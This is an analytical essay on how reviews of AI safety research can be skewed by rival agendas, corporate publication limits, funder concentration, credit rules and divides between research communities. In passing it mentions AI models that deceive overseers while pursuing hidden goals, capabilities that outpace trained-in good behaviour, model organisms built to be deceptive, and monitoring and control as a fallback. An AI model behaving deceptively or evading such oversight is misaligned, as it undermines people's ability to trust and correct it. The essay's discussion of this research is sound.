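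Arb Research has an entry for roughly the same kind of work, under the name "iterative alignment". It summarizes the method as "Nudging base models by optimising their output", estimates that more than 500 people work on it in some sense, and lists Shah and Dragan, two of the agenda's authors, among the researchers. The entry explains why the method might be expected to work in a chain of claims that uses the word "assume" eight times. The assumptions include that models do not develop goals of their own during training, that it is hard for a model to succeed in deceiving people at the first attempt, and that models learn to think in roughly human concepts. The entry then lists eight critiques.

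A newcomer might take iterative alignment for routine engineering after reading Google DeepMind's agenda, but think it depends on a series of lucky breaks after reading Arb Research's list. Neither description is false, but Arb Research's fits Google DeepMind's plan only in part. Shah and colleagues openly share its assumption that progress will be fairly smooth, but they do not assume that deception is unlikely to succeed. They are most concerned about a model that pursues its own long-term goal while pretending to be well behaved, and they plan a second line of defense, including monitoring and restricted access, in case training fails. Arb Research's entry, however, describes a whole category of work, and its list has a separate entry for control.

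Its wording is also more favorable to some other programs. Its entry for unlearning says that developers can erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model with fewer resources than retraining would take, "thereby making the model safer". It lists one critique. Shah and colleagues, who would gain from a working method of unlearning, write that such a method has so far been hard to find and that unlearning may do too much damage to useful abilities. If Arb Research had described unlearning as it described iterative alignment, the entry would have begun by assuming that developers can find the dangerous knowledge, remove it without harming anything else, and stop anyone from putting it back.

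### Advocates outside the companies

People who don't work for AI companies also have programs to defend. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares reviewed about a dozen approaches to making AI safe and concluded that most of the field was not working on the central problem. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment.

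Soares calls the central problem the "sharp left turn". In his view, an AI system's abilities will at some point start to spread quickly to new areas, but the good behavior its developers trained into it will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more children, but once humans became intelligent enough, they invented birth control. An AI system might likewise do well on everything its developers reward, then become much more capable and pursue something else.

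Soares judged each plan by whether it would help with this problem. For most of them, Soares wrote a short speech for an imaginary version of the researcher and then replied to it. In a footnote, Soares counts about three approaches that tackle part of the problem and have MIRI's support. One other, John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, might help if it succeeded far beyond Soares's expectations. Wentworth suspects that there is a common format for concepts, which people could use to understand an AI system's thinking. Two more approaches might add a little safety. In Soares's view, the remaining nine or more either assume the problem away or try to go around it.

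MIRI supported about a fifth of the approaches on the list but three of the four that came out best. Soares points this out in a footnote and says "it's no coincidence", because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, almost everyone whose work Soares thinks would help. This is believable, since Soares was not generous to MIRI's projects either and estimated that they would need a century to succeed at the pace of the previous decade.

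The ranking depends on the sharp left turn, and several of the researchers whom Soares criticized doubted that it would happen. Soares had written an imaginary speech in which Shah and Richard Ngo proposed to train the system carefully and "hope for the best". Shah agreed that the real plans did not engage much with a sharp left turn, but thought it unlikely and was trying to solve the problem in futures that seemed more probable. Ngo put the chance that Soares was right at perhaps 20%.

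Three years later, Shah and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption, approximate continuity. If abilities grow smoothly, experiments on current models are a good guide, and agent foundations, the theoretical work that MIRI supported, can be postponed. A sharp left turn would make that work more urgent because the experiments may reveal little about what matters most. Both assumptions are debatable, and each favors the kind of work its author's organization was already doing.

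Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center worked on one of the plans, objected that the standard was too vague. That plan, eliciting latent knowledge, aims to train a second system to report what an AI model knows. Soares had suggested that it would fail if the model gained abilities by some route other than ordinary training. Christiano replied with four such routes, including a model that searches for better strategies internally and one that designs new algorithms, and argued that none of them would make the plan fail. He asked for a concrete case in which it would. Wentworth sided with Soares on this point, arguing that if the hardest part is stating the problem precisely, researchers who work only on problems they can already state will miss it.

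Others complained that Soares had described their work incorrectly. He had imagined a version of Wentworth who worked mainly on an account of human values. Wentworth replied that this was "not actually what I spend most of my time on" and had only come up once in conversation. A researcher working on eliciting latent knowledge wrote that the team did not expect its method to reveal whether an AI system was being deceptive, since the system might not know.

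A co-author of the paper on truthful AI, which Soares had criticized first, quoted a passage from its appendix in which the authors had already written that truthfulness would not avoid all the known difficulties of alignment. Part of their aim was to propose truthfulness as a goal for AI governance, so Soares had faulted the paper for failing at something they had not attempted.

### Tests of a fair description

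The most useful question to ask about a summary of a rival's work is whether the rival would recognize it as an accurate account of what they are trying to do and why, even if they reject the verdict. Ngo and Shah disagreed with Soares about almost everything that mattered, but both could say which parts of the speech imagined for them were accurate. Wentworth could have corrected the mistake about human values in one short message.

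Soares knew this and showed a few of the dialogues to the people concerned, but stopped because it delayed the post too much. In the comments under *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, one critic said they would have been embarrassed to publish "imaginary paraphrases of researchers" instead of quoting what they had written. A defender replied that checking every section of such a wide survey would take too much work and, after a quick look through the comments, doubted that Soares had misrepresented anyone. Wentworth's reply alone shows that this doubt was wrong, but the point about work is reasonable for one person writing about a dozen plans. It is less persuasive for Shah and colleagues, who thank only Google DeepMind staff for comments and could easily have sent three sentences to Anthropic and OpenAI.

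Consulting a rival does not always prevent disputes. Stuart Armstrong was developing a method for an AI system to work out how its goals apply in new situations. Soares consulted Armstrong and, at Armstrong's request, printed real quotations in place of an imaginary speech. Soares then summed up the method as having image classifiers ask people to label ambiguous pictures. Armstrong replied that this was "a minor aspect of our current methods", which Armstrong had repeatedly tried to play down. When the two sides still disagree, the reviewer can print the rival's objection beside the summary. On a forum this happens almost automatically, since replies appear under the post.

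The age of the sources is easier to check. Shah and colleagues cite the 2025 version of their own company's safety framework. For competitors' research plans, they cite documents from 2022 and 2023, though elsewhere they cite Anthropic's 2024 safety policy and a 2025 paper by its researchers. An author who can find nothing newer can at least use the past tense, writing "OpenAI planned in 2022 to focus on" instead of "OpenAI focuses on".

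A fair review also includes criticism of the authors' own program. Shah and colleagues do this quite well. They report experiments in which debate failed, and they devote part of the agenda to arguments against their assumption of continuity. Arb Research lists critiques of both the companies and the programs, including one called "On Google's Safety Plan". But the number of critiques can be misleading, as the contrast between iterative alignment and unlearning shows, because the programs with the most critics are often just the largest.

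Readers can also check whether authors hold their own work to the standard they use to exclude other people's. Shah and colleagues would have had trouble keeping interpretability in the agenda if they had applied their maturity test evenly. They could have written instead that they prefer methods they can test on current models, which would have avoided the problem and described their choice more accurately.

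## Employers and funders

Employers and funders decide which research is paid for and published, usually well before anyone writes a survey. Even a reviewer who holds every research program to the same standard can only review the work that results. These decisions also change the baseline share of coverage that a fair reviewer would give each program. If a company publishes forty papers on one problem and none on another, a reviewer who draws evenly from the literature will reproduce the company's priorities without favoring the company.

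### What companies and universities write about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared corporate and university research using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With a language model's help, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

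Most of the comparisons use fractional authorship, which credits each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Without this rule, a company would get full credit for any paper with one of its employees among the authors.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens after release. To show this, they searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-stakes topics. They found that 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) were on these topics.

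Both percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, and a paper can match a keyword without being about danger. Only 18% of the papers that matched on finance, and 26% of those that matched on medicine, counted as safety research. The rest presumably include many papers on building better financial or medical tools.

The gap is also small. If companies had written about these topics at the universities' rate, they would have produced about 93 papers in five years instead of 67. The gap looks even smaller when broken down by topic.

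| Topic | Company papers (share of 1,527) | University papers (share of 3,578) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
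| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. On the other six topics combined, companies published slightly more than universities relative to their output, about 3.5% against 3.2%. These sums are approximate because a few papers match two topics. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, which gives their researchers a reason to write about hospitals that is unrelated to companies' incentives. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, so they did not neglect that topic. Their higher rate does fit the idea that business shapes research, since customers complain when a chatbot makes things up.

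Strauss and colleagues write that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Their numbers better support the claim that hardly anyone in either group writes about them. They work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, and they recommend that companies open their data on deployed systems to outside researchers. Disclosure is also one of their eight high-stakes topics. They state their affiliation and their three funders on the first page, and they print enough numbers for readers to check the arithmetic. The project's aims may well have influenced the choice of the word "severely", but they don't make the counts wrong.

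The citation figures are stronger evidence of company influence. Company papers on generative AI received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, mostly for research on alignment training and testing models. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. The true gap in citations is probably larger, because the data omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's recorded total for all its papers was 17,709.

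When Strauss and colleagues counted safety papers instead of citations, the companies' dominance mostly disappeared, except for Google DeepMind's. A reviewer who looks for influential papers will therefore get a more corporate picture of the field than one who samples papers at random, though both approaches are fair.

### A map of company research from 2024

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), looked only at companies, to help other funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. It covered 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed the company as an affiliation.

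Four categories accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. Of these, 31 were on better ways of training models on human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness to unusual inputs, and 9 on tests for dangerous abilities. There were three papers each on power-seeking and honesty, and two each on unlearning and "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove that a system will behave safely. One paper was on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, to test safety methods on them. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control or on the safety of many AI systems interacting.

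Since companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what each company stood to gain from each category. They considered three incentives: safety work can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, and make its product more useful. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback for safety and then found that it also made chatbots more helpful. Debate was too undeveloped to improve any product on sale, so it brought less reputational benefit. They left companies' values out of the analysis on the grounds that it is unclear how values translate into choices between programs and that companies may become more driven by profit.

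Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies would have little additional reason to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and that these areas might progress slowly without outside money. The forecast has a mixed record. Control was not among the three, and by late 2025 Arb Research listed teams working on it at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Arb Research also listed an Anthropic study that tests lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models, which is very close to the definition of model organisms that Delaney and colleagues used. So at least one of the three areas attracted company researchers within about a year.

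The map also depended on earlier field reviews. Delaney and colleagues built their categories from seven main sources, including the survey by Ji and colleagues and a 2022 document from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the research. If a reviewer leaves out a program, neither a later analyst who borrows the reviewer's categories nor a foundation that relies on the analyst will notice that companies are neglecting it. Omissions can spread in this fairly ordinary way without anyone being biased.

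The first version of the study missed some relevant papers because of an error in the code. Delaney and colleagues corrected the error, apologized, and left the old version available.

### What employers let their staff publish

Researchers can only count papers that companies release, and companies have become more careful about releasing them. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for publishing research to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to the Investing.com summary *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The company blocked some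 papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the lab held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding the second kind does not make Google look better, but it still deprives reviewers of evidence.

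Selective publication by a company can distort a review even when the reviewer is careful. Suppose a company's researchers test a safety method 20 times, and it works 8 times and fails 12 times. The company publishes every success but only a third of the failures. A reviewer who cites every published result will count 8 successes and 4 failures and report that the method works two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Neither counting self-citations nor searching thoroughly would reveal the problem, because the missing results are unavailable to reviewers. A six-month publication delay is less serious, since an annual list can include the paper the following year.

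How far this applies to safety research is uncertain. The scientists were describing the lab's research in general, and Google DeepMind has kept publishing safety results that don't obviously benefit it, including negative results on sparse autoencoders and a 2025 paper on why deception detectors are hard to evaluate. But those papers make methods look bad without making Gemini, Google's main model, look worse than a competitor, so they are weak evidence about the kind of paper the scientists said was hard to publish.

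Publication counts don't settle whether companies withhold research for commercial reasons. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention commercial secrecy as a possible cause, along with the lab's growing responsibility for Gemini, which would leave its staff less time to write papers. Output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell chatbots. Some of the drop may reflect papers that had not yet reached the database.

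Reports about other companies are similar, and the companies dispute them. Two people told The Information that Meta had begun to require additional review before its FAIR laboratory could publish (Kalley Huang and Cory Weinberg, *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*). Meta's spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both can be true, since extra review might delay or discourage papers without blocking any.

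Four people told Wired that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that the research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. This has no direct bearing on technical safety papers, but it is a case in which a researcher objected to the company's rules and quit over them.

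In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind's British staff had signed contracts barring them from criticizing Google for life. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). One employee told the Post that even if a court would not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

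The dispute began over military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon, and spoke publicly despite the clause. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reported that a Google executive then told British staff the company would not enforce it against people who criticize Google after leaving. Google has also removed the part about former employees from its new contracts, and says that staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels. Employees want that part removed from the old contracts too, which seems reasonable because a later executive could more easily withdraw a promise than restore a deleted clause.

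The clause matters for field reviews, even though it does not govern which papers the company approves. Former employees are some of the best people to write these reviews because they know a company's research program from the inside and no longer depend on it for a salary. Someone who had left Google DeepMind and published a harsh assessment of its safety agenda would apparently have been breaking a contract. The new contracts drop the restriction only for people who have left, so current staff presumably still can't criticize the company in public.

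An employer can also change whom researchers answer to. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes Google's plan to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, and fears that the team will lose access and independence. It is too early to say whether the team's published work will change.

### The largest philanthropic funder

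Outside the companies, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds far more safety research than any other foundation, at least by the number of papers that credit it. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. They classed 2,328 as AI safety papers, then searched the first pages and acknowledgments for a fixed list of safety organizations and funders. Open Philanthropy received credit in 120 papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, received credit in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

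These figures show that Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropy for conference safety papers, but it is credited in only 120 of the 2,328 papers, or about 5%. It is credited in a fifth of the roughly 600 papers with a link to any organization or funder on the list. Such links have become rarer as the field has grown, from five of nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the people who now write safety papers for these conferences don't seem to depend on the traditional safety funders.

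The count probably misses some of the foundation's influence. A researcher paid by a nonprofit that depends on the foundation's grants may have no reason to thank the foundation. The search also covered only the start of the acknowledgments, and conferences are a poor place to look for some research programs. The sample contains nine papers on AI control, although two frontier labs have control teams.

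The gap between 120 and 10 is a practical problem for anyone whose work the foundation doesn't like. If there were several funders of similar size, a researcher who criticized one could apply to another. With one large funder, people have more reason to be tactful about its favorite programs, including in reviews. But the number of acknowledgments can't show whether anyone has acted on this incentive.

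Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's 2025 list, which discloses this at the top. The list names the foundation, under its old or new name, as a funder of several programs, including unlearning, red-teaming and a mixed group of tests for properties such as honesty. One of the 57 items under red-teaming is the foundation's announcement of the research it wants to fund.

Arb Research treats unlearning, which the foundation supports, more gently than iterative alignment, which the industry pays for, but this is not good evidence of bias toward the foundation's programs. Companies pay for unlearning too, and Arb Research lists no critiques of inoculation prompting, a training method that it describes as funded by most of the industry. A proper test would compare the wording and number of critiques across all of the roughly 70 programs, with and without the foundation's support, and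 allow for the size of each program. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be hard to do well from the list alone. Arb Research names funders but does not collect figures, so a program that gets 2% of its money from the foundation looks the same as one that gets 90%.

The two textbooks are some evidence that funders don't directly control what reviewers write. Open Philanthropy paid for the *AI Safety Atlas*, and according to Arb Research it also funds the Center for AI Safety, whose director wrote the other textbook. If Open Philanthropy dictated what reviewers wrote, the two books would probably not differ so much in which programs they give a chapter.

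A foundation can also influence reviews indirectly, by helping to decide which ones exist. Compiling a list of 800 links or writing a textbook takes months of work that few people can do unpaid. If a group with a very different view of the field can't find a funder, no reader will see its review or be able to check it for bias. The foundation's choice of research programs has a similar effect. It may support a program because the work is good, in which case reviewers ought to give the program more space. But reviewers may also give it more space because the money has produced more papers, and the acknowledgments would look the same in both cases.

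### Who gets credit for a paper

An employer's estimated share of the field depends on how papers are assigned to institutions. In the 2026 conference study, 107 of the 2,328 safety papers (4.6%) had at least one Google DeepMind author, 74 had at least one from OpenAI, and 51 had at least one from Anthropic. When the researchers instead credited each paper to the organization that had led the work, Google DeepMind's total fell to 42 (1.8%). MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, came first with 48, and Mila had 46.

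The researchers acknowledge that they did not apply this rule evenly. They credited a company only if its employees led the paper. MATS could get credit from an acknowledgment alone, and Mila sometimes got credit for papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. The order of the top three may therefore depend more on how the researchers assigned credit than on the research itself.

The total of 107 is more useful for judging who shapes the field. A Google DeepMind employee who mentors a student may choose the question and the method, in which case the company has influenced the paper even if the student did nearly all the work. The total of 42 better reflects whose staff did the research, though it omits the hours the company's employees spent on the other 65 papers.

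Fractional authorship is a compromise, but it raised the companies' share of safety papers from 33% to 37% in the data from Strauss and colleagues. It cut the companies' count from 383 to 255 and the universities' by a larger proportion, from 795 to 438. Crediting only the leading organization is also a reasonable correction for large teams, but it lowered the companies' share and reduced Google DeepMind's by more than half.

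The rule for counting a paper as a company's affects judgments of favoritism. Suppose that 10% of the references in a Google DeepMind survey have at least one author from the company. Against a baseline of 4.6%, which counts papers with any author from the company, the odds ratio is 2.3, which might just mean that the company's papers are better known than average. Against a baseline of 1.8%, which counts only papers the company led, the odds ratio is 6.0, which looks much more like favoritism. The second comparison is a mistake because it applies different rules to the references and the baseline.

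## Research communities that overlook each other's work

A review could be unbalanced even if every company published all its research and no funder had favorites. Reviewers search with the words their colleagues use, start from the reading lists they learned from, and ask people they know what they have missed. These steps will tend to miss work by a group that studies the same problem under a different name.

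Following up references, the usual remedy, can make the problem worse. Suppose two communities have each written 100 papers on a question, and each gives nine out of ten references to its own papers. A reviewer takes 20 papers from one community and collects their 600 references, of which 540 go to that community and 60 to the other. The reviewer then keeps only the papers that turn up at least three times, which is a sensible way to leave out minor work. If the references fall at random within each community, about 90 of the home community's papers will pass and about two of the other's. A disinterested reviewer would have split the list evenly, but almost 98% of this one comes from the home community, even though nobody in the example has promoted anything.

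### Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is the neighboring field where this is most likely to happen. Its researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, mostly from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept the 6,442 about safety or ethics, and linked people who had coauthored any of them. They then dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

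Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves:

*Homophily = co-authorships within a camp ÷ all co-authorships counted*

Of the co-authorships among safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% were within one camp. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their co-authorships inside their own camp, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a co-authorship between the camps counts against each camp's percentage but only once in the total. A network with 100 co-authorships within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between the two would give almost exactly these percentages. If its members had paired up at random, each with the same number of co-authorships, only about 51% would have stayed within a camp.

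Roytburg and Miller also tested the result against two null models, which are artificial networks with no real divide in them. One kept the network but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the people in it. The other kept each person's number of co-authors but randomized who those co-authors were. They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

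Beating these models is easier than it sounds, because authors are labeled by their papers and co-authors share at least one paper. If every paper were labeled by coin toss and each author were put in the camp of most of their papers, two people with three papers each would land in the same camp 62.5% of the time if they shared one paper, and 75% of the time if they shared two. Shuffling labels among people does not account for this effect. A fairer test would shuffle labels among papers and then work out each author's camp again.

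Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% incorrectly. They say that these collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one side, but 51% of the authors in their network have mixed records. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have co-authored with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, so counting those people alone would give a homophily of 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some of the mixed authors to a camp, but they don't explain how.

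According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the table behind this claim measures authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher in the network, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Connections between any two groups of these people would depend on the same few prolific authors, so the concentration is very little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

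The best evidence of separation in *Mind the Gap!* is more modest. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps along a chain of co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The appendix to the 2025 preprint complicates this evidence, because only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, which makes them less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

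### What the keyword lists do to the result

Roytburg and Miller label papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which they took from each camp's own surveys, including Hendrycks's textbook on the safety side. A paper that matches keywords from only one list is labeled pure safety or pure ethics.

Roytburg and Miller classify "interpretability" and "human feedback" as safety terms, and "transparency" and "human-in-the-loop" as ethics terms. Yet they point out that interpretability and transparency researchers both want to make opaque models easier to understand. Two teams could run the same experiment and be classified in different fields because one was writing for a fairness conference.

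Random labeling errors would pull homophily toward the chance level and make the divide look smaller. But labeling researchers by vocabulary could make it look larger, because people who write together pick up the same words. Sorting researchers by whether they write "behavior" or "behaviour" would also make their co-authorships look very insular.

The checks on the keywords could not have caught this because, according to the preprint, the 75 safety papers and 75 ethics papers in the test set came from the same surveys that supplied the words. The test set also included 75 unrelated papers. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. A language model then removed nearly half of the papers the keywords had selected, but it couldn't recover safety papers that used none of the listed words. It was also instructed to drop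 surveys with no new contribution, which are probably among the papers most likely to cite both camps.

The language model also classified each paper's main topic as safety or ethics. Comparing those classifications with the keyword labels would be an easy way to find out how much of the divide is due to vocabulary.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared AI ethics and AI safety papers without using keywords. Their ethics sample is all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Their safety sample has 1,780 papers, some from their earlier systematic review and the rest from the websites of 35 organizations and from individual researchers. The titles and abstracts of the two samples have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved toward ethics, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making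 all papers sound alike. Both camps now work on explaining models' decisions, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, so they can share many topics while seldom working together.

The choice of sample also affects how much overlap with ethics a review finds. The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), argues that AI safety covers far more than existential risk, so a sample that starts from it will overlap more with ethics. A sample built around *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) would overlap less, since that agenda openly sets aside "many non-existential safety and social issues".

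Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that researchers in one camp "rediscover" ideas from the other without citing them. They didn't count citations, and neither did Roytburg and Miller, who considered citations too noisy a sign of collaboration. Citation counts would be the most useful data for judging field reviews, because a reviewer can cite people without having worked with them.

Roytburg and Miller argue that each camp passes its blind spots on to governments. They cite the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which they say largely neglected bias and fairness. But the report did not drop bias until its 2026 edition.

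### Two hundred papers from the insiders' canon

Insiders' lists also shaped a study of collaboration within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the forum LessWrong by social science PhD students at Columbia University, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the three institutions with the most papers, but universities were the best connected, and the students concluded that the labs are "surprisingly insular".

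They ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it has strong ties to others with high scores. For each joint paper, the strength of the tie between institutions A and B is:

*Tie strength = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)*

A ten-person paper split evenly between a lab and a university gives a tie of 3.3. If nine of the ten work at the lab, the tie is 2.3. A paper written entirely inside one institution adds no tie. A lab may therefore score low because it is insular and publishes alone, or because it works with small nonprofits instead of famous universities. The share of each lab's papers with at least one outside author would have measured insularity more directly, but the students don't report it.

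They collected the papers by hand, aiming to cover what practitioners regard as the canon. They started with landmark papers, followed discussions on X and safety forums, and searched for prominent researchers on Google Scholar. They then compared the result with four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of a Berkeley research center, a Harvard syllabus, and the references in Hendrycks's textbook. The same textbook therefore helped to define AI safety for both this study and *Mind the Gap!*, which gave it a lot of influence without Hendrycks having to promote anything.

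A reading list of canonical papers probably makes the labs look more insular than they are. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers are cited more than university papers, so the list is likely to include a lab's big in-house paper but much less likely to include a smaller paper by a student whom one of the lab's employees mentored.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the mentoring program MATS, made a related objection in the comments. MATS has contributed to about 185 papers. Programs like it draw mentors from other institutions, so leaving out their papers might explain why universities seem so central. Kidd estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar organizations would bring the total to 400 or 500. Kidd has an interest in MATS papers being counted, but the 2026 study of conference papers supports the point. In that study, Google DeepMind employees appeared on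 many more safety papers than the company had led.

A commenter posting as josh l argued that the selection rule was really whatever a few insiders treat as canon, and that the students should say so because it shapes their conclusions. josh l noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the sample, and suggested adding a citation analysis.

Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which other people or institutions would balance it. The students had considered citations but found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age, and citations are harder to interpret than co-authorships. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the results in such a fragmented field, a reasonable fear given the trouble with keywords in *Mind the Gap!*. They agreed that a larger sample would be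 an important check and planned to try one. They also accepted that the universities' lead might be an artifact, since people in mentoring programs may list their graduate school as their affiliation.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for an August 2026 sociology conference, appears to come from the same project. It describes the corpus as "purposive", emphasizes the individual researchers who connect universities with companies, and omits the earlier claim about insular labs.

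### Interpretability under two names

The clearest case of two groups overlooking each other is within interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) attributes it to historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with text, were publishing analyses of what language models know about grammar by 2016, and started a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. The approach was new for images, but in 2021 Olah's former OpenAI colleagues, by then at Anthropic, applied it to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing similar goals for years.

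Many people joined the mechanistic community from outside NLP, often because they feared that AI could cause human extinction. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous AI. NLP researchers rarely saw this work, and the mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, also describes the NLP community as mostly unaware of the mechanistic research at first.

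When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper co-authored by Hendrycks failed to engage "with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and cite some of their own early papers as precedents, so they have a stake in the argument. But they discussed it with Olah and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda before publishing.

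Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that people use "mechanistic" in four ways. It can mean an explanation of how a model's internal parts cause its output, any study of a model's insides, any work by the mechanistic interpretability community, or all interpretability research. Under the third meaning, a paper's label depends on who wrote it. Activation patching is a technique in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. Nanda's popular 2022 guide counted this technique as mechanistic but classified the paper it credited with the technique as not mechanistic.

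A review that selects papers by the term "mechanistic interpretability" can overlook related NLP research. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes work on mechanistic interpretability, circuits, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and steering vectors. It excludes "outdated works" that are not relevant to the foundations of mechanistic interpretability or to recent methods. This rule could exclude older NLP work, which will look irrelevant to the foundations if the field's founders didn't know about it.

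A fair review of the NLP work would go back to at least 2016 and include papers from NLP conferences, especially on probing. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal values to see what information they contain. Early probes sometimes seemed to extract more information from random values than from a trained model's, and NLP researchers spent years working out better controls. Omitting that work denies the researchers credit, and newcomers who don't know about the mistake can easily repeat it.

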